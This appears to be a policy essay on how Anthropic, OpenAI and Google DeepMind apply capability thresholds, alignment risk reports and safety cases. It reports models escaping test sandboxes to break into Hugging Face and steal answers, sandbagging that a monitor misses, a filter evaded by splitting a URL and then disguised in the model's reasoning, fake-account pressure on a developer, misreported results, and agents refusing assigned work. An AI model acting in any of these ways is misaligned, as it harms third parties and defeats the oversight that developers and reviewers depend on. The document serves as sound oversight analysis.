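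### Did the wording delay it, or did a forecast trip it early?

A critic could argue that Anthropic kept the threshold from being met by rewriting it. The company removed the lower threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out. In April it adopted a more demanding meaning of "double", and in July it added a second baseline, one week before the date of the models covered by its August report. It then told the public "not yet" when the estimate was just below two. It finally declared the threshold met five days after METR published its doubts.

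Anthropic could reply that it announced early that the threshold had been met. It based the announcement on a forecast, when its latest model had not met the threshold and the best outside estimate of the acceleration ranged from hardly any to nearly threefold. It could have used that uncertainty to delay the decision for months. There was also a reason for each rewrite. Version 3.0 was ambiguous, and steady progress probably should not trigger a test for runaway improvement. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

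The second account explains the November decision better than the first. A company determined to avoid its threshold would hardly have announced that expected progress was enough to meet it, even if it was worried about investors' lawyers. But the second account doesn't explain the August decision. Anthropic could have relied on a forecast then too, since it had an estimate near two and signs of acceleration, yet it used the uncertainty to report that it was below the threshold. The company's willingness to count a forecast seems to explain the difference between the two decisions at least as much as the pace of its research does.

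The loss of the lower threshold probably matters more than the July rewording. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met even the stricter July definition by the middle of that month, so the rewording may not have changed the result. The lower threshold was based on an entry-level researcher, which an assessor can picture and set tasks for. It would have given people a warning while they still had time to argue about what should happen next. Version 3.4 says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, but doesn't include one.

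The delay, if it was one, did little visible harm, since METR agreed that the July models were low-risk and the declaration did not require a pause. A similar delay would be more serious for a trigger meant to guard against immediate danger, because a company moving at double its usual pace makes eight months' worth of progress in the four months it spends deciding whether its pace has doubled.

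## What followed when other thresholds were reached?

Anthropic took months to declare that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Developers have acted faster on some other thresholds, sometimes before they were sure that a model had reached one. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and with a model called Astra that August. So developers do sometimes act on the triggers they choose for themselves. But in all three cases the developer also decided what the trigger required and whether it had done enough, and then released the model.

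### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold covered models able to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording was vague, but Anthropic noted in its announcement that doubt about whether a model was far enough below the threshold counted in favour of applying the ASL-3 protections.

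Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon. Some outside testers also reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. It called the protections precautionary, although under its own rule this doubt was enough to require them.

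Anthropic had decided on the protections before it had this evidence. After launching Sonnet 3.7 earlier that year, it chose to apply them to its next top model, even if they proved unnecessary, to practise using them. By the time the doubt arose, Anthropic had already built most of what the threshold required, so treating it as reached took little extra work.

The protections included classifiers, separate AI models that read the conversation and block dangerous answers, and rewards for people who reported ways around them. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. A model's weights are so large that these limits would make copying them out slow for a thief. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

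### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI uses three tests as early indicators, each with a set passing score. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three. It improved most on simulated networks, completing 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with eight for the previous model.

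In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and that the model had solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI could have used these points to discount the test results, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse and theft for a model rated High in cybersecurity. It also requires safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which obliges developers to follow their published frameworks.

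OpenAI denied this. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous.

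The watchdog's reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's has some basis. According to the framework's table, a model able to get past OpenAI's controls becomes a danger to the company "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But that phrase is in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on long-range autonomy, it would add very little to that requirement.

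The framework also provided for OpenAI's argument. It lists several claims that a developer can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, including that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could have accepted the duty and tried to meet it with this claim, but it would have needed evidence. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, and that its internal monitoring, which reviewed the model's work only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a report on those safeguards.

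In the same document, OpenAI therefore treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason to consider the threshold reached, but doubt about its autonomy as a reason not to apply the extra duty. A US government testing centre had found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy, but it makes it harder to rule out.

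OpenAI accepted the safeguards against misuse, which it had spent months building, and disputed the ones it had not finished. This is consistent with a company trying to avoid an obligation, but it would also happen if OpenAI had honestly thought of the two duties as separate all along.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra, because of its cyber abilities and its ability to act autonomously. This did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its own rules in February.

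### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. They escaped to the open internet through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not know about, and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine.

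OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical, the level above High, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many critical, well-defended systems in real use and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels", with no human help.
- It can devise and carry out novel cyberattack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

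*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who thought the models had already met this definition. The second condition looks especially close to what happened. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed Sol as High, and in September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so neither model in the attack received that label.

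OpenAI may have been right about this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical but conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. It is also debatable whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target or the strategy was "novel". But for anyone who hopes to rely on such definitions, the most troubling part of the record is that two models attacked a real company without anyone telling them to, and the wording left it unclear whether they had reached the highest level.

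### Astra

OpenAI moved much faster with its next model, Astra. After a few days of evaluations, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

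On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The most persuasive evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts watched the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra received the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and a goal. After 29 hours it had a working attack that took control of the computer from inside the browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

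OpenAI also reported that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but warned that it might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of it.

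This evidence fits the first condition better than the second, though imperfectly. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI did not show that Astra could produce exploits at every level of severity. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company determined to avoid the threshold could have used these gaps to make a reasonable case that it had not been reached. OpenAI instead applied the threshold as it was presumably intended, which it had not clearly done with Sol.

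### What the threshold caused

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, but it attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident rather than to the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached Critical. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident, to strengthen the systems in which it trains its models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) much the same, that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

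The company's account of 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), helps to separate the two causes. ("Reinforcement learning" in the table is training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.)

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face |
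| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models | Hugging Face |
| Pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Threshold |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | Threshold |
| Limiting access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at release | Threshold |
| Holding back the largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Unclear, probably both |

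The division is rough. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and the incident may have made the company more likely to see danger in Astra's results. Without the incident, the threshold would probably still have led to tighter security and a later release, but there is no good reason to think it would have led to the two-week pause.

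The framework made a stronger promise that if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. This is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI only had to *specify* the standards and would write them itself. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when Astra did, the framework's detailed examples of safeguards still covered only the High level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August.

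OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. Whether that kept the promise depends partly on when the promise took effect. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical. It restarted its largest paused run on 28 August, before formally confirming the level on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement.

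### Why these triggers tripped

It helped that the evidence came from concrete tasks, because anyone with the same software can check whether an exploit takes control of the machine. When experts found that Astra had attacked a weakened browser, they could have called the result inconclusive, but they ran the attack again on the real browser and removed that doubt. Anthropic had no equivalent test for the research threshold that it declared met in November 2026.

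The "cannot rule out" standard probably mattered even more, because both companies used it to act before they knew whether their models had dangerous abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability. A developer that waits for definitive evidence might trigger its threshold 40% of the time if the model has the ability and 2% of the time if it doesn't. If the threshold isn't triggered, there is still about a 38% chance that the model has the ability. A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out the ability might trigger its threshold 95% of the time if the model has the ability and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If that threshold isn't triggered, the chance is only about 8%.

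The drawback is more false alarms. With these numbers, about 30% of the models that trip the second threshold don't have the ability, so their developers will have restricted them unnecessarily. That is tolerable if the restrictions are light, as ASL-3 was for a company that had already decided to adopt it. A developer facing a halt would find false alarms much more burdensome, and would have a reason to decide that it could rule out the ability after all.

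The standard also doesn't specify what counts as ruling something out. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex's failures on Irregular's challenges were not enough to rule out High, but a less cautious company could have decided that they were.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they are on record only if the developer announced them. If a developer should have declared a threshold met but didn't, the case would be missing. The models in the Hugging Face attack may be an example. The recorded cases are therefore enough to disprove the claim that self-chosen triggers never trip, but not to estimate how often they trip when they should.

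### Who decides that the safeguards are enough

Both companies kept the power to decide whether safeguards are good enough for release once a model reaches a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

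The standards are worded more loosely than the thresholds. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make itself "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that this could reasonably be read in several ways. The company chose a qualitative reading that required significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and rejected stricter readings that would have covered unlikely paths or required perfect defences.

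The requirement could have been much stricter than "significant obstacles" without going as far as perfect defences, which would have been absurd. Anthropic's best evidence was a public contest in which 339 people got past its classifiers on a first question about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of about 50 hours each. However, the contest used an earlier system. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. At launch they covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds named in the threshold.

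OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number or test for deciding when they do. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's testers found six universal jailbreaks of its main monitor. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about 10 hours. OpenAI decided that the six did not justify delaying the launch, because users would face other layers of defence and it could repair the gaps. That decision may well have been right, but it is hard to say how many jailbreaks would have led OpenAI to delay.

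For Astra, OpenAI cited large improvements. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at hiding its intentions when told to. When testers instructed it to underperform on one set of questions without being caught, a monitor reading its written reasoning noticed less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch a model that chose to do this on its own. Capability thresholds depend on models showing what they can do, so such a model might never be found to have reached one.

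### How close these cases come to alignment

None of the three thresholds was a defeater of an alignment claim. A model that can write a zero-day exploit may still be entirely obedient. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and described it as its most aligned model to date in the same announcement.

The "cannot rule out" standard would also be hard to apply to sabotage. Developers can often rule out an ability in a weak model because the model fails at much easier tasks. No comparable result rules out hidden disloyalty, so a defeater that tripped whenever a developer could not exclude sabotage would trip for every model. The developer would have to say how much doubt is too much, which would again leave the threshold to its discretion.

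OpenAI's framework comes close to an alignment defeater in one place. It lists "trying to escape a container", which is very nearly what the two models did in July, as an example of evidence against the claim that a model follows instructions. But this is only an illustration, and the framework does not require a pause in response. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework commits it to checking the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. The two-week pause went well beyond that, and OpenAI chose it after the attack.

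## Do published alignment arguments say what would overturn them?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published full arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, so readers can check whether these arguments include a statement of what would prove them wrong.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first such argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company's policy might later impose. They put the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the conclusion covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and future models within a specified scope. A model outside that scope needs a new argument even if nobody has seen it misbehave, so the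 scope serves part of the purpose of a defeater, though it isn't one.

### Eight claims

By August 2026 the rehearsal had grown into a section of more than 60 pages in Anthropic's Risk Report. It mainly concerns two models Anthropic had on 15 July, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could misuse its access inside an organisation, such as spoiling safety research, planting flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copying itself out of the company's control.

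Anthropic makes eight claims about these risks. The right-hand column gives the plainest counterexample to each.

| | Anthropic's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model hides its reasoning or its abilities from monitors when testers ask it to |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A familiar kind of misbehaviour does serious damage |
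| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Somebody later discovers it in one of these models |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Somebody finds a situation in which a model does something disastrous |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitors miss repeated attempts, or staff react too late |
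| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | A thoroughly misaligned model gets past them in an exercise |
| 7 | Threat modelling is sufficient | A serious incident happens by a route that Anthropic didn't list |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Somebody turns out to have planted a hidden goal |

As worded, none of the claims includes an observation that would defeat it, a numerical limit, a date or a consequence. An outsider could supply the missing observation much more easily for some claims than for others. Claim 1 is the easiest because it is about an ability, and testers can tell a model to hide something and see whether anyone notices. OpenAI's test of Astra's ability to underperform unnoticed does not defeat Claim 1, because Astra isn't one of Anthropic's models, but it shows that people can make the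 relevant observation. Claim 7 is much harder because the clearest evidence against it would be a disaster.

Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether anyone has seen it yet and how widely it shows. *Pervasive* misalignment affects what a model does across a wide range of situations, while *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is roughly

$$\text{chance that it exists}\times\text{harm it would do}\times\text{chance that nobody stops it}.$$

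Anthropic has already seen some misalignment, so for the known kind it can argue only that the harm would be small and that someone would stop it. For unknown, pervasive misalignment, it gives no separate argument that the harm would be small, and it says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work. Its argument about this second kind therefore depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

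### The claim about what nobody has seen

Anthropic supports Claim 3 in four ways:

- It found no severe pervasive misalignment in its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. This suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely" in the new ones.
- It has deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and their misbehaviour was not subtle. This makes unknown misalignment "somewhat unlikely".
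- It thinks a model would hardly misbehave in use without having done so in training, which again makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- Its alignment assessment, a large set of behavioural tests, gave the models many chances to misbehave, and it found nothing of this kind. This makes it "unlikely".

Each line of evidence alone supports at most "unlikely", but the conclusion is "very unlikely". That inference is fair if the four lines are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts with a 20% suspicion and each line cuts the odds to a third. Together, the four reduce the suspicion to 0.3%. But the arguments from earlier models, from training and from the assessment all depend on staff noticing any misbehaviour. If a model can hide it, those three fail together, and the remaining one leaves the suspicion at nearly 8%. A result that defeated Claim 1 would therefore also remove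 most of the evidence for Claim 3, even if nobody had caught a model doing anything wrong.

Nobody can observe the *unknown* misalignment that Claim 3 concerns, because it becomes known as soon as somebody observes it. If a reviewer discovered next spring that Mythos 5 had been spoiling research all along, this would be strong evidence that Claim 3 was wrong in August. But in the next Risk Report, the discovery would belong under known misalignment, which is assessed by how much harm it does. Although this classification is reasonable, Claim 3 could keep appearing in successive reports unless someone goes back and scores the old version.

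A score of that kind would be informative, because researchers keep finding previously unknown misalignment. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (July 2026), Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more failures in frontier models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. These failures occurred in simulations and don't amount to severe pervasive misalignment. But each was unknown until somebody built a scenario that exposed it, which is some reason to expect that others remain.

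On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It says Anthropic had described both issues in earlier system cards. On that account, the incidents were known misalignment and counted against Claim 2 more than Claim 3.

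They did change the conclusion. Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low", and according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), it did so because it had become more uncertain in general about how models behave in cybersecurity settings. This is the best evidence that bad news can change the conclusion of a published alignment argument. But the change was a judgment call. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so another team might have left the rating unchanged, and no stated defeater would have shown that team to be wrong.

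### Limitations are not defeaters

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, and evaluation awareness may be more common, than Anthropic believes. Models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as the models grow. Some forms of context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

Anthropic's four limitations cover the right subjects, and a company that wanted to hide the weak points of its argument would probably not have published them. But they concede that the company may be wrong without describing what someone would see if it were, as a useful defeater would. Three of the four compare the truth with what Anthropic "believes" or "expects". To tell whether one of these had come true, a reader would need to know what Anthropic believed, preferably as a number.

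Evaluation awareness is the easiest of these to quantify. Anthropic could have written in August that it would reopen Claim 3 if more than 40% of the audit transcripts for a later model showed the model acting on a suspicion that it was being tested. The 40% threshold is hypothetical, but Anthropic's own measurements would have exceeded it within three months.

### When a model recognises the test

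Anthropic audits its models by having them act in a large number of simulated situations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, quotes the results from the system card:

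| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The figures in the table clearly rise, but they aren't comparable with the UK institute's figures for the 2025 models, which measure how often a model mentioned the possibility of a test.

Cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The direction is uncertain because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make the audit too reassuring, or may decide that nothing in front of it is real and do things it would otherwise avoid. The second effect may partly explain the break-ins in July, because the models had been given every reason to think that their targets were simulated.

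In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs with the original prompt, and in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a single sentence in the prompt would determine whether the same model meets a defeater set at "cheats in more than 10% of runs".

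In the same post, peralice reports that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the other environments. When the grader did flag a run, the model's explanation was so plausible that peralice at first took the flag for a bug, then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Human reviewers who dismiss a flag as a false alarm may be relying on the account of the model they are supposed to be checking.

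Experts who have studied the same behaviour can also disagree about it. During a UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic's training had improved or because the models had recognised the evaluation. Improved training would support a claim of alignment, while recognition of the evaluation would undermine the evidence for it. A defeater that counts only bad acts would not be triggered in either case.

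Deceptive alignment, the worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, is an extreme version of the problem. A deceptively aligned model would behave well because it is being observed, while keeping other goals, so its test results could look exactly like an honest model's.

Capability tests don't have this problem to the same degree. A model may hide an ability, but a single working exploit shows that it can write one. No single good act shows that a model is aligned, and a bad one doesn't always show that it isn't. Anthropic once set several agents to look for training data that would make a model misaligned without human reviewers noticing. One wrote in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others joined it in refusing to work. Some people would call that good character, but Anthropic found it worrying. According to 凤凰网, slow progress led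 a human supervisor to discover the refusal, but only after three days.

### Silence in the logs

If the misbehaviour is rare, even thousands of tests may miss it, so Anthropic also relies on monitoring the models' ordinary work inside the company. Its argument for Claim 5 resembles the four steps between a false claim and a tripped defeater. A model would probably need many attempts to cause serious harm. Many of those attempts would be monitored, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff would then act.

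On this reasoning, finding nothing is evidence that there is little to find. That holds if the search is good, but Anthropic has disclosed one search that wasn't. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The company had overlooked another set of transcripts, which it noticed in August while gathering files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

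So the record existed for about seven months before anybody read it properly. During that time Anthropic published its report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in it "generally clearly represented". That finding could still be right, since evidence that nobody has found can't be misrepresented. One break-in during a faulty test is also far from severe pervasive misalignment. But the case shows that "we have not seen it" may mean little when nobody has said where they looked.

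Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases again is a useful check on the method, though the company already knew how to recognise them. Using Claude as the reviewer weakens the evidence for Claim 3 in particular, because if Claude models shared a pervasive and hidden misalignment, a Claude model reading the transcripts might not report it. The Risk Report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

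Detection may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one case in the Risk Report, Mythos 5 tried to fetch a web page although its rules forbade internet access. After a filter blocked the attempt, the model split the address into fragments to get past it and, in its written reasoning, passed this off as a harmless connection check. Anthropic established what the model was really doing by decoding its internal activity. Supporters of Claim 1 can point out that the trick failed, though sceptics can reply that the report would not include one that succeeded.

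### What METR could see

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR made minor changes but kept all of its conclusions.

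Reviewers in that position can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence they are shown and say where they disagree, but they cannot discover that somebody forgot to search a set of transcripts. METR saw more when it reviewed the 2025 rehearsal, for which Anthropic supplied other materials as well as drafts. It saw far more in its November review of the section on automated research, where it had extensive private data and could question the company's answer of "not yet".

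In 2026, METR had its best access for judging how fast Anthropic's research was going, and much less for judging whether the models were secretly misaligned. That seems the wrong way round, because outsiders can at least estimate the pace of progress from public benchmarks, whereas nearly all the evidence for Claim 3 is in Anthropic's logs. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

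### Arguing from inability instead

Google DeepMind avoided much of this difficulty by arguing about what a model could do rather than whether it is loyal. Its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend. The company argued that even a disloyal Gemini 2.5 Pro would not be good enough at scheming to cause severe harm.

The argument has two parts. To do severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in. And in tests on stand-in tasks, the model lacked at least one of the two. With $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness,

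$$H\Rightarrow(S\land A),\qquad \neg S\lor\neg A,\qquad\text{therefore }\neg H.$$

This argument has a built-in defeater. If a model passes the tests for both abilities, the safety case no longer applies to it, and nobody has to interpret the model's motives. DeepMind also released the tests, so outsiders can run them. This makes the argument much better than Claim 3. Its weakness is that the defeater requires both abilities, and a model skilled enough at stealth might fail a stealth test on purpose.

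*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six assurance specialists, who spent about four person-months on it with little involvement from DeepMind. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own possible defeaters, but they also found a good deal missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind also had not made clear whether the case covered only the model itself or also its tools and memory, or said whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

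The reviewers' most damaging finding concerns the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind supported this partly by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which the reviewers judged closer to an intuitive analogy than to an evidence-based claim. They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, but a saboteur with the same access would have needed to hide only one change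 until it took effect.

If the reviewers are right, the built-in defeater is too narrow, because a model with mediocre stealth and the right access could do severe harm without passing the tests meant to give warning.

The argument is also bound to expire. Developers want models that understand their own circumstances, so DeepMind is working to create one of the abilities whose absence makes the argument valid. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that the case should explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and that reviewers should ask how long it is meant to last. The nearest thing to an expiry date is a rule in the model card that if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes later models will too, until the next regular round of testing. Judging by Fable 5.2, anyone making the same argument about the newest models at the end of 2026 could hardly rely on a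 lack of situational awareness and would have to show that the models were bad at stealth.

It is also uncertain what would have happened if Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research, in which case defeating the argument would not have revoked any decision.

### What an open defeater commits anyone to

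In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which shares two authors with the review, reused the same safety case. It imagines a company called RobotCorp that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write code for its products. RobotCorp borrows DeepMind's argument to show that the agent won't scheme. The authors soon found a difference between the two settings. They withdrew the inherited justification for oversight and developed a part of the argument about overseeing the agent's code.

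That is what ought to happen when someone sustains a defeater, and it happened partly because no product was waiting to be released. The paper also examines a promise to take the agent out of use and raises three doubts about its timing. Time passes between detection and response. The agent's abilities may grow during the period the claim covers. RobotCorp may also have already shipped the agent's code inside robots working next to people, in which case switching off the agent doesn't remove the danger.

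The paper's table marks some defeaters "open" and others "acknowledged, unresolved". This is more honest than listing only defeaters the authors have answered. In Assurance 2.0, a claim challenged by an open defeater counts as unsupported until somebody settles the doubt.

Outside that method, the labels create no obligations. A developer can mark a doubt "open" without specifying who will investigate it, by when, or whether the agent can keep writing code in the meantime. "Acknowledged, unresolved" is worse, because it could mean that someone weighed the doubt and accepted it, or only that someone read it. A developer could get credit for candour by publishing a long table of such entries and still deploy the model the same day.

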